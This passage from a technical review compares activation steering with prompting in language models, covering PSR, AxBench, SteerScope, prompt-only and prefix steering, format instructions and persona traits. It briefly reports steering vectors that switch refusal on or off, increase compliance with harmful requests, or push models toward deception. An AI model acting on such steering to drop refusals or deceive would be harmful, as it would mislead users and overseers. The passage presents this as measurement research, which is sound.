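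Heyman and Vandeputte report similar trends for the other two models and the other traits. In every case, they measured the error on text written by the prompted model, so a low error doesn't show how close the activations stay once the steered model continues from its own words. One could measure this by letting the steered model write a reply, running the prompted model over the same reply, and comparing the activations, but they didn't make this comparison.

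### Similar activations from different vectors

An intervention can be small and predict the prompted activations without showing how the prompt works. PSR is small, and the relative errors are evidence that it predicts activations, at least on prompted text. To show how the prompt works, PSR's vector at a given layer would also have to correspond to what the instruction contributes at that layer.

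Heyman and Vandeputte tested this by comparing the steering vectors that different methods learned for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors from gated and constant steering at all layers, both trained by activation matching, had low similarity, even at layers where both methods reproduced the prompted activations well. At most one of the two vectors at such a layer can therefore match the direction that the instruction adds, and possibly neither does.

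This couldn't happen if the copies were exact. Suppose an intervention at all layers reproduces the prompted activations exactly up to layer $l-1$. Layer $l$ then receives the same response activations as in the prompted run, and only the instruction's tokens are missing. To get the right output, the intervention has to add exactly the local shift. Two exact copies would therefore have to make the same addition at every token.

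An approximate copy of the accumulated shift constrains the vector at each layer much less than an exact copy would. If the accumulated shift has length 10 and a layer's own contribution has length 1, a relative error of 0.2 is a distance of 2, twice the layer's contribution. The vector at that layer could therefore point in almost any direction without making the accumulated error look large. The constraint is weakest at layers where the instruction adds almost nothing.

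Heyman and Vandeputte attribute the dissimilar vectors to joint training, which adjusts each vector to improve the match at later layers as well as at its own. One layer's vector can also correct another's error. This helps the overall match, but no single vector has to capture the prompt's effect at its layer.

The single-layer steering vectors were more similar to one another, and nearly at right angles to the all-layer vectors for the same layer, which makes sense because the two kinds of vector have different targets. The difference-in-means vector was most similar to the gated-steering vectors trained by activation matching. So the total effect of an instruction to flatter may have a fairly stable direction, even if the contributions of individual layers are hard to recover.

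### Whether behaviour can determine a vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can never single out one steering vector. They assume that the model's output changes smoothly with its activations, that the test prompts are varied enough to reveal differences in the trait, and that steering has some effect on the output. For small changes, the logits (the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities) then follow a linear approximation:

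$$o(A+\alpha v)\approx o(A)+\alpha Jv$$

The matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation $A$. If $Jv_0=0$ for some nonzero vector $v_0$, adding any multiple of $v_0$ to the steering vector $v$ leaves the logits the same, so infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect. For example, if the activation has three entries and the output depends only on the first two, the vectors $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,2,50)$ have the same effect.

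The argument is valid, but it needs a suitable $v_0$ to exist for all the prompts in question, which the three assumptions don't guarantee. The vocabulary has many more entries than an activation, so every direction could affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore rely on an approximate version, in which most directions affect the output very little. As evidence, they report that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably along only 59 of 4,096 directions in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. But a model may be sensitive to a direction along which its activations rarely vary, and they acknowledge they haven't proved the connection. With one activation per prompt, the experiment also couldn't have found more than 200 directions.

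Even where the argument applies, only the part of $v$ that has no effect is arbitrary. The effect $Jv$ is fixed, and so is the part of $v$ that produces it.

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and politeness. They then added a random vector of length 1, at right angles to the steering vector, and had classifiers score the replies for the trait. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. The test is less demanding if the steering vector is much longer than 1, because the added vector would then hardly change it.

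They also compared difference-in-means vectors with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The scores may be similar only because neither vector changed the trait much, and the reported comparison has no unsteered baseline to rule this out.

Some of their other results fit the claim less well. When they tested different kinds of prompts, the added vector changed the truthfulness and agreeableness scores on the ordinary prompts by about 0.7 standard deviations. They attribute this to more variable classifier scores, but a change expressed in standard deviations has already been divided by the variability.

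The logits are a more serious problem. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering did. A vector with $Jv_0=0$ would not have changed them. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that the logits changed even more when they replaced the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But this replacement typically moves the activation $\sqrt2$ times as far, so one would expect the added vector to change the logits about 0.71 times as much as the replacement does, even if the model were equally sensitive to all directions. For Qwen, the ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73.

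The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Different vectors can get similar scores for a trait while changing the model's output in different ways, so a high trait score is poor evidence that a vector represents the trait.

Training on response likelihood doesn't penalize a component that leaves the output unchanged. Activation matching usually does, because the component stays in the residual stream and increases the loss even if it changes no logit. The dissimilar all-layer vectors show that matching activations still doesn't determine each layer's vector.

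Dissimilar vectors may still affect the model in similar ways. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. They obtained the vectors by difference in means, training on response likelihood, and preference training, and added each at the same layer. Cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, though random directions in so many dimensions would rarely exceed 0.05. For each vector, they identified the connections between attention heads and feed-forward networks that carried most of its effect. These sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector also accounted for most of another's effect.

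Cheng and colleagues also tried to interpret the vectors by finding the words whose logits each vector raises most. For one trained vector, this gave unrelated fragments of text. When they passed the vector through the value computation of individual attention heads before finding the top words, those words included "forbidding" and "safety". An intervention may therefore be easier to interpret if one traces what later layers do with it. But these experiments covered only refusal and didn't include prompts, so they don't show that an instruction acts through the same connections.

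### Replacing one layer at a time

To find out what a prompt does at each layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing its effect at one layer at a time, while all the other layers process the instruction as usual. The instruction stays in the input, but the response tokens can't attend to it at the chosen layer, so a small intervention has to supply the missing effect.

The target is only the local shift, unlike in their single-layer steering. No other intervention can correct the vector's errors, and the layer receives the true prompted activations rather than imperfect copies. If the loss also compares only that layer's output, it does not favor changes to the vector that would help later layers.

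If the remaining error were small, one direction with a varying strength would describe well what the instruction adds at that layer. If it were large, either the instruction must be adding several directions there, or the gate must be unable to predict the strength from the activation. One could tell these two cases apart by giving each token its best possible strength and checking whether the error remains.

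Heyman and Vandeputte propose this procedure but don't carry it out. It also wouldn't show whether the model relies on the direction the procedure finds. To test that, one could remove the direction from a prompted run and check whether the model still follows the instruction.

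## Control and side effects compared with the prompt

The tests of faithfulness used replies that the prompted model had already written. In practice the steered model writes its own replies, which may show the trait more or less strongly than prompted replies and may differ in other ways. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two on personality traits and on AxBench. PSR at all layers, trained by activation matching, scored higher than the prompt on all five models they tested this way. Other researchers ran a broader test and confirmed the advantage on AxBench's own measures, but they also found substantial side effects.

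### Personality traits at equal coherence

Raising the coefficient usually brings out more of a trait but eventually makes the text incoherent, so Heyman and Vandeputte compare trait scores at equal coherence. They use binary search to find the coefficient at which a method's replies are as coherent as prompted ones. At each step, the steered model answers the evaluation questions, and GPT-4.1-mini scores the coherence of its replies from 0 to 100. They raise the coefficient if the replies are more coherent than the prompted ones and lower it otherwise.

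A method's coherence rarely matches the target exactly, so its trait score is interpolated between the two nearest settings. For example, if a method has a trait score of 80 at coherence 92 and 90 at coherence 88, its interpolated trait score at coherence 90 is 85.

The prompt scored 91.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, 95.7 on Llama-3.1-8B and 71.6 on Qwen2.5-7B, while all-layer PSR scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 at the same coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte give no margins of error for these averages over three traits, so PSR's leads of 1.0 and 0.7 on the Llama models are best treated as ties. Its lead of 12.3 on Qwen is much larger. Constant vectors at all layers also beat the prompt on two of the three models. The best single-layer interventions scored below the prompt by about 10 points on Qwen and 20 on the Llama models.

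PSR's lead over the prompt on Qwen may come more from its adjustable strength than from the filtering of its training examples. If Qwen follows an instruction only weakly, the experimenter can increase PSR's strength, but the prompt is fixed. A more forceful prompt might close part of the gap, but the comparison used the benchmark's standard instructions. Filtering probably isn't the main reason for the lead. It should help most when PSR is trained on response likelihood, but all-layer PSR trained that way on the same filtered replies scored only 65.7, less than the prompt.

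Adjusting the strength also allows a range of behaviour that the prompt doesn't. When Heyman and Vandeputte lowered the target coherence to 80, all-layer PSR scored 98.6, 99.2 and 96.8. On Qwen, it scored 25 points higher than the prompt, but with less coherent replies.

### AxBench and the loss of relevance

AxBench tests narrow concepts rather than personality traits. A typical concept is "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", and the steered model has to work it into its answers to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2: $C$ for how clearly the concept appears, $R$ for how relevant the answer is to the instruction, and $F$ for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

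$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/R+1/F}$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. A good answer that never mentions the bridge therefore scores 0, and so does a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the question. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.

For prompting, the original AxBench paper reports overall scores of 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B, both below those of all-layer PSR. Heyman and Vandeputte also break the scores down, with slightly lower totals for the prompt:

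| Model | Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompt | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 0.720 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PSR, all layers | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 0.871 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Constant, all layers | 1.016 | 1.281 | 1.022 | 0.783 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.054 |
| Gemma-2-9B | PSR, all layers | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 | 1.120 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Constant, all layers | 1.260 | 1.550 | 1.044 | 1.053 |

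On the smaller model, PSR scored 0.345 points higher than the prompt for expressing the concept and 0.333 points lower for relevance. The overall score still rose because it is the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores, which depends most on the lowest of the three, and the prompt's lowest score was usually the concept. For example, an answer that scores 0 for the concept and 2 for both relevance and fluency has an overall score of 0. If it scored 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, its overall score would be 1.2.

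On Gemma-2-2B, the student mentions the concept more than its teacher does and answers the question less, and AxBench scores this as an improvement. On Gemma-2-9B, the two behave more alike.

The table also compares PSR with constant vectors, which have no gates. On the larger model, constant vectors produced answers that expressed the concept even more strongly than PSR's but were clearly less relevant. The gates may help by leaving alone the tokens the model needs to answer the question.

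### A wider range of side effects

A model can still give relevant, fluent answers after becoming worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with a crime. To look for such effects, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a set of 15 measures, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They applied it to 23 methods, including both forms of PSR, prompting and several kinds of fine-tuning, on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

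Of the 15 measures, one is AxBench's concept score, eleven measure side effects, and three concern other languages and the training data. Two of the side-effect measures are AxBench's relevance and fluency scores. The other nine cover general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics problems, truthfulness, precise instruction-following, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The model takes all these tests while steered towards a concept that is usually unrelated to them. For instance, it may have to solve an equation while being steered to mention bridges.

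Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects into one number. For measure $j$, let $x_j^0$ be the unsteered model's score, $x_j$ the steered model's score and $s_j$ the range of the scale. The composite side effect is

$$D=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^0-x_j}{s_j}$$

with the sign reversed for measures on which a lower score is better. A value of 0.10 means that the model lost, on average, ten percentage points of each scale.

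Running PSR at 14 coefficients between 0.2 and 5 gives a curve of side effects against concept expression, while prompting gives a single point. On both models, no activation steering method at any coefficient expressed the concept more than the prompt did without a larger composite side effect than the prompt's. At the coefficient with the best overall AxBench score, all-layer PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

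These gains are relative to the unsteered model. Yang and colleagues don't say so where they report the 1.30, but no other reading fits the scale. On a related set of questions, prompting alone raised the 9B model's concept score by 1.08, so a further 1.30 would take it past the maximum of 2. PSR's lead over prompting is much smaller, about 0.3 points.

The related set consists of English instructions for 50 concepts, and for these Yang and colleagues give separate results. All are changes from the unsteered model, in points on the two-point scales:

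| Model | Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PSR, all layers | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PSR, one layer | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.377 | 0.321 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
| Gemma-2-9B | PSR, all layers | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 |
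| Gemma-2-9B | PSR, one layer | 1.223 | 0.326 | 0.142 | 0.935 |

This independently confirms Heyman and Vandeputte's AxBench result. Outputs steered with all-layer PSR again expressed the concept more than prompted outputs did, lost more relevance, and scored higher overall. The training responses and the steering prompts came from a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the result doesn't depend on the original training set. Single-layer PSR did worse than the prompt overall on both models, and on every measure in the table for the smaller one.

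Relevance and fluency make up only a small part of PSR's composite side effect. On the 9B model, relevance falls by about 0.10 of its scale and fluency by about 0.05. The average loss over all eleven measures is 0.12, for a total of about 1.32, so the other nine must average about 0.13. The same calculation for the 2B model gives about 0.10. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different sets of concepts, and they include losses that the prompt would also have caused. Still, most of the harm seems to be to abilities and habits that AxBench doesn't test.

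### How far the comparison depends on its design

Few users would care equally about algebra and social bias, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights instead of weighting all eleven side effects equally. For more than 99.8% of the sets on both models, prompting was "undominated", meaning that no other method both expressed the concept more and had a smaller composite side effect. When they drew weights that favoured only a few of the measures, the figure fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. So for a user who cares about only one or two abilities, some method may express the concept more than prompting does and have a smaller side effect.

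Being undominated is a modest achievement, however. The prompt doesn't dominate all-layer PSR either, since PSR expresses the concept more.

PSR's larger side effects may also be due to its stronger effect, so the fair comparison is at equal strength. At the lowest plotted coefficient where PSR's effect was stronger than the prompt's, its side effects were already larger. This comparison is only approximate, because the coefficients are some distance apart and PSR's effect may already have been noticeably stronger at that point.

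The design may also put PSR at a disadvantage because, at each point on the curve, PSR uses one coefficient for all the concepts, although the best value usually differs between steering vectors. Some concepts therefore get more steering than they need, and their side effects count toward the average.

### Why both results can be right

The two papers agree on what they both measured but combine the measurements differently. AxBench's overall score is a harmonic mean, so a gain in concept expression can make up for a loss of relevance. SteerScope plots concept expression on one axis and all the losses on the other, so gains don't offset losses. On the 9B model, PSR gained 0.33 more than the prompt in concept expression but lost 0.16 more in relevance and 0.06 more in fluency. PSR has the higher harmonic mean, but on SteerScope's graph neither method beats the other on both axes.

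The persona results are also compatible with this, because equal coherence rules out only one kind of side effect. The coherence judge accepts wrong answers that make sense, so a model that had lost much of its general knowledge could still pass. Yang and colleagues tested no personality traits. Although neither paper measures this, PSR may have smaller side effects for traits than for concepts, because a model can flatter the user in almost any answer without getting the facts wrong, whereas mentioning a bridge in the middle of a proof disrupts the proof.

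An intervention that copied the prompt more faithfully would have the prompt's side effects and few others. The coefficient may explain part of the difference between PSR and the prompt. The best coefficients for all-layer PSR in SteerScope were 2.0 on the 2B model and 2.5 on the 9B model. If PSR was trained here at strengths of at most 1, as it was in the persona experiments, these coefficients pushed the activations well past the training target. The extra concept expression and the extra side effects could then both come from overshooting the prompt rather than imitating it badly. One could check this by measuring the activation error and the side effects together as the coefficient rises from 1.

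### Steering only a few tokens

PSR can change the activations at every token of a reply, whereas a prompt adds its keys and values once and later tokens attend to them. Two groups have tried to make steering more like prompting by intervening only at a few early tokens. Neither tested PSR or trained its vectors to match prompted activations, so their results are about when to steer, not how well steering can copy a prompt.

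Bao and colleagues' prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV) adds a constant vector, scaled by a coefficient learned in training, to the first two and last two tokens of the user's input at a single layer. The model then writes its reply without further steering, and the vector influences the reply's tokens through attention.

In a preliminary test on ten concepts per model, Bao and colleagues compared steering different sets of input tokens. Steering the whole input gave the highest concept scores but made the answers worse. On Gemma-2-9B, the best concept score was 1.41 with the whole input steered and 1.14 with four tokens steered, but the best overall score was lower with the whole input (0.71) than with four tokens (0.92). Steering the first two and last two tokens worked better than steering four tokens at either end.

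They then ran AxBench on 500 concepts for each of the two Gemma models and 100 concepts for Qwen2.5-32B. PrOSV did best when trained with a preference objective, with overall scores of 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.102 on Qwen. Constant vectors trained the same way but applied at every token scored 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982, and prompting scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060. Steering four tokens therefore beat steering every token on all three models, and beat prompting on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen. The 2B scores aren't comparable with those in Heyman and Vandeputte's test, because the two tests used different sets of concepts and different layers.

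The difference between steering four tokens and steering all of them was far larger in a test of side effects. Bao and colleagues gave the steered models school mathematics problems, with inputs averaging about 1,000 tokens, and averaged the results over 50 concepts. Each cell below gives the percentage of problems solved, followed by AxBench's overall score on the same answers:

| Model | Unsteered | Prompt | Vector at every token | Vector at four input tokens |
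|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0 | 61.0 / 1.03 | 5.6 / 0.70 | 50.3 / 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0 | 88.6 / 1.33 | 4.2 / 0.75 | 66.8 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0 | 93.4 / 1.47 | 6.9 / 0.90 | 79.2 / 1.08 |

Steering every token left the models almost unable to solve the problems. Steering four tokens preserved much of this ability, but on the Gemma models this is partly because the steering had less effect on such long inputs. On Qwen, PrOSV was better than the every-token vector at both steering the model and preserving its ability to solve the problems. Prompting was best at both on all three models. Prompting also preserved the most accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gemma-2-9B scored 74.0% unsteered, 62.1% with prompting, 56.2% with PrOSV and 41.3% with the every-token vector.

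These results support SteerScope's conclusion with different methods and a third, larger model. They also show that prompting itself does damage, so some of the damage comes from having to bring up an irrelevant concept.

One advantage of steering over prompting was that it was harder to override with contrary instructions. Bao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the test instructions to tell the model to keep the concept out of its answer. The most resistant vectors used preference training and acted at every token at full strength. They were also among the most harmful to the models' other abilities, and reducing their coefficient to 80% or 50% didn't remove this trade-off. PrOSV offered a better compromise between resisting the instructions and preserving those abilities.

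### Stopping after the first token

Zhu and Zhu steer from the last token of the input through a chosen number of tokens in the reply, which they call Prefix Steering. They use an ordinary difference-in-means vector. In their first experiment, on OLMo 3 7B, they steered the model towards refusing harmful requests and measured its general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. For each number of tokens, they tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the one that produced the most refusals while preserving at least 80% of the unsteered model's MMLU-Pro score.

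Steering briefly had most of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to the model's abilities. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steered only the last input token of a request for drug synthesis instructions. The model began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

They then compared one-token and five-token interventions with steering throughout and with prompting, on two sizes of Qwen3 (1.7B and 14B) and two of OLMo 3 (7B and 32B). The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing a sentiment, being polite, giving the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and giving it as plain text. They also tried a second steering method that rotates the activation towards the vector without changing its length. The short interventions often retained much of the control of full steering and usually preserved more of the model's ability, though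 full steering sometimes had a stronger effect.

Neither prompting nor steering was better on all five tasks. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave more control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in a box. An instruction to use plain text would then have to overcome this tendency, while an instruction to use a box would match it. If this is right, steering is most useful for behavior the model tends not to produce. However, the evidence is a single pair of tasks, and Heyman and Vandeputte found prompting hard to beat for formatting instructions in general.

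The formatting tasks also show that the effect can last long after the steering stops, because the model works through the whole problem before it writes the final answer. With refusals, the word "Sorry" could carry the effect forward, because a refusal naturally follows it. It is less obvious how the text of a mathematical argument would carry a preference for plain-text answers. The effect could also persist through the cache, where the steered token's altered keys and values remain available for later tokens to attend to. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations. One could test them by restoring the original keys and values after the first few words and checking whether the behaviour continues.

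Brief steering can be compatible with the large shifts measured at some tokens throughout a prompted reply, because those shifts are mostly the model's response to keys and values that the prompt supplied at the start. PSR is designed to reproduce that response directly at each token, while a brief intervention supplies a different early cause and lets the model respond to it. Training a brief intervention to match the activations of a prompted reply would combine the two approaches, but nobody has done this yet.

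### Size and age of the models tested

The evidence that PSR can equal or beat a prompt comes from five 2024 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the two Gemma-2 models. Yang and colleagues used only the same two Gemma-2 models. Bao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, also from 2024, at up to 32 billion parameters. Zhu and Zhu tested the newest models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, again with at most 32 billion parameters. None of the four studies tested any of the much larger commercial models.

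The results show no consistent trend that could be extended to larger models. In Heyman and Vandeputte's AxBench test, PSR's lead over the published prompting score shrank from 0.140 on the 2B model to 0.045 on the 9B model, which would fit with larger models following instructions better. In SteerScope's English test, the lead in overall score grew from 0.10 to 0.15 between the same two sizes. PrOSV beat the prompt on the 2B and 32B models but lost to it on the 9B model.

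## Which prompts resist distillation

Researchers have tried steering vectors on prompts that might be harder to replace than prompts for personality traits, including formatting rules, identities such as Marie Curie, and system prompts that state a preference. Unlike an instruction to flatter the user, an instruction to answer in the data format JSON requires different things at different places in a reply, such as an opening bracket at the start, quoted labels along the way and a closing bracket at the end.

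### Format and language instructions

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) developed the fixed-projection method that Heyman and Vandeputte later used as a baseline. They wrote pairs of requests that differed only in the instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for valid JSON. They computed the difference in mean activations at the last input token and scaled it to length 1. While the model answered a new request, they added this vector to every token's activation at one layer, choosing the coefficient so that the activation's projection onto the vector matched its average under the instruction. They used held-out requests to pick the layer for each instruction, and didn't steer if no layer helped.

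The vector comes from just before the reply begins, so it captures how the model represents the instruction at that point, which may differ from what the instruction does fifty tokens later. Stolfo and colleagues looked up which words each vector promotes. The JSON vector promoted brackets, and the German vector promoted German words such as "die" and "im". They take this as a sign that the vectors capture the right features. But the Urdu vector promoted "Islam" and "Pakistan", English words associated with places where people speak Urdu, so it may push the model towards a topic as much as a language.

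IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a short program can check. When the input contained no instruction, the models satisfied about 10% of its format rules by accident, for instance by writing a sentence that needed no comma. Steering raised this to roughly 30%.

Heyman and Vandeputte repeated the test with PSR on the same four models, using 12 types of format instruction and requests to answer in one of 14 languages. They fixed the global strength at 1 instead of tuning it. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of instructions followed, averaged over all types. The second is the same average without the five types that contain a variable detail, such as the number of sections. "Responses" means training on response likelihood, and "activations" means training by activation matching.

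| Model | Prompt | PSR, one layer, responses | PSR, one layer, activations | PSR, all layers, responses | PSR, all layers, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 / 67.6 | 62.8 / 69.7 | 29.3 / 29.3 | 69.0 / 78.8 | 48.8 / 58.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 / 67.8 | 54.9 / 60.7 | 39.0 / 42.9 | 68.7 / 77.6 | 61.2 / 65.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 / 63.4 | 62.7 / 72.6 | 22.3 / 27.2 | 61.1 / 68.7 | 54.1 / 61.0 |
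| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 / 85.4 | 66.1 / 72.3 | 47.5 / 56.7 | 71.9 / 78.1 | 71.3 / 78.7 |

A prompt's effect on a model's responses can be fairly easy to reproduce even when its effect on the activations is hard to reproduce. Phi-3-mini followed 11.9% of the instructions with neither prompt nor steering. Single-layer PSR kept 84% of the prompt's gain over that baseline when it was trained on responses, but only 29% when it was trained to match activations.

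Distillation failed most clearly on Gemma-2-9B. With the best distilled intervention, the model followed 71.9% of instructions, almost 14 points below the prompt, and its replies were less coherent (82.3 out of 100, against 94.8 with the prompt). All-layer PSR trained by activation matching was the better replacement on this model, with 71.3% of instructions followed and a coherence of 95.1. Gemma-2-9B also followed the written instructions far more reliably than the other three models, so a replacement had less room to improve on the prompt.

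Heyman and Vandeputte found several instruction types for which training hardly reduced the activation-matching loss. They conclude that changes along a single direction can't capture what the prompt does in these cases. This is a reasonable inference, but a poor choice of layer could also have contributed to the single-layer results. The single-layer interventions used the layers Stolfo and colleagues chose. For Phi-3-mini, this was layer 16 of 32 for 15 of the 26 formats and languages. The lists for the other models also repeat a layer exactly halfway up. This looks like a default for cases where no layer had clearly worked, though the lists don't include a reason. All-layer PSR doesn't require choosing a layer, and on Phi-3-mini it raised the activation-matching score from 29.3% to 48.8%, though the prompt still did much better.

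### Instructions with an argument

Five of the format types need an argument, a detail that changes from one request to the next, such as the number of sections, the number of bullet points, or a particular closing sentence. A single intervention per type can't supply this detail. Suppose half the training examples ask for two sections and half for five, with the same questions in both halves. The steered model receives only the question, so it will write the wrong number of sections at least half the time. More directions or a better gate wouldn't help, because the number is missing from the input.

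Stolfo and colleagues had this problem with an instruction to end a response with a given sentence, such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" Their vector is an average over examples with different closing sentences, and they suggest that it therefore loses the specific sentence each user asked for.

Leaving out the five types changes the comparison with prompting considerably. All-layer PSR trained on responses then beats the prompt on three of the four models, by 5 to 11 points, and single-layer PSR trained the same way beats it on two. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt still leads by almost 7 points. Arguments also aren't the reason single-layer activation matching did so badly on Phi-3-mini, since it scored 29.3% whether or not the five types were included.

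The two published averages give an estimate of the scores on the omitted types, assuming all the languages together count as one type. On Phi-3-mini, all-layer PSR trained on responses followed about 53% of the instructions with arguments, compared with 80% for the prompt and 20% for the unsteered model. PSR probably does better than chance because some of these instructions set only a minimum, such as highlighting at least two passages. A model that highlights many passages satisfies most such requests without being given the number.

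If a prompt's argument is a quantity, the steering coefficient can partly replace it. Stolfo and colleagues computed a single vector for conciseness from instructions like "The answer should be brief". When they asked Phi-3 for a movie plot, it wrote 324 words without steering, 203 at a coefficient of 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. But the relation is only approximate. Raising the coefficient from 5 to 10 cut 25 words from the plot but increased the number of sentences from 9 to 10, so the coefficient couldn't reliably produce exactly three sentences.

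A word has no such scale, so they computed a separate vector, from 20 examples, for each word that a reply had to include. This worked for including words, but the vector computed from "ensure the word does not appear in the answer" promoted the word it was meant to exclude. They excluded words by subtracting the inclusion vector instead.

Instructions to avoid a word probably resist distillation because naming a word makes the model represent it, even when the instruction is to avoid it. With the full prompt, the model can also attend to the instruction's other words, and later layers can use them to suppress the named word. A vector taken from one layer and one token may contain mostly the word itself. An accurate copy of the prompted activations throughout the reply would have to include the suppression, so the failure applies to this kind of vector, not to every possible distilled intervention.

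Another solution is to generate the intervention from the instruction. HyperSteer, one of the baselines in Heyman and Vandeputte's AxBench test, trains a second network to predict an intervention from the steering instruction and the user's prompt. In principle, such a network could produce different vectors for instructions asking for three sections and for five, but Heyman and Vandeputte didn't test it on format instructions. A network that needs the instruction as input each time is also a less compact description of what the prompt does.

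### Adding the intervention to the prompt

The other way to supply the argument is to leave the instruction in the prompt and steer as well. This no longer replaces the prompt, but it worked better than either method alone. Heyman and Vandeputte combined the written instruction with single-layer PSR trained on responses, and report that the share of instructions followed rose from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini, from 66.8% to 83.2% on Gemma-2-2B, from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B.

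The prompt text can specify the number of sections while the intervention strengthens the model's tendency to divide its reply into sections. Stolfo and colleagues combined text and an intervention in the same way to control length. They asked for at most one, two, three, four or five sentences and added the same conciseness vector, with a coefficient of 20, in every case. Compliance improved for all five limits, although the vector contained no information about which limit applied.

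Combining PSR with the prompted instruction lowered coherence by 2.4 points on Phi-3-mini, 4.1 on Gemma-2-2B and 6.0 on Mistral-7B, but hardly at all on Gemma-2-9B. PSR learned to produce the whole effect of an instruction from unprompted activations, so adding it to activations that the instruction has already shifted can push them too far. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* calls this risk oversteering, meaning that too much emphasis on an instruction harms accuracy and text quality. Its remedy is to compare the steered and original next-word distributions at each step and adjust the steering strength accordingly.

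### Identities and personality traits

Format rules are demanding because a program checks them exactly. Asking a model to be Marie Curie is demanding for a different reason, as a convincing reply may need her biography, her field and her manner of speaking. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also listed as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours, including personas like this one.

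For each behaviour, they followed the persona-vectors benchmark's procedure and computed a difference in means at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, rather than training a vector to imitate a prompt. This kind of vector did worst of the steering methods in Heyman and Vandeputte's persona tests, so a trained intervention might still produce behaviours that it can't.

GPT-4.1 scored the replies for the target behaviour from 0 to 100. The averages for four of the five categories were:

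| Category | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, varied widely. Steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than the prompt at capital letters.

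Bas and Novak propose that steering can amplify a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge that isn't active in the context. They didn't test this explanation, and its weakness is that a prompt like "You are Marie Curie" supplies only a name. The model recalls the rest from its weights, so a vector would only have to trigger the same recall. It may fail to do so, perhaps because the model looks up facts at the tokens of the name, which the steered input lacks, but that would be a failure to retrieve knowledge the model already has. One could check by scoring the replies separately for accurate biographical details and for style.

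Prompting's lead on social types doesn't fit the explanation well either. Bas and Novak count a pirate's vocabulary as external knowledge. But when Blank and colleagues used difference-in-means vectors on Qwen2.5-7B to study how traits pass between models, a single vector made the model talk like a pirate and another made it write like Shakespeare. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang produced the style less than 20% of the time, though baby talk seems unlikely to need more knowledge than Shakespearean English.

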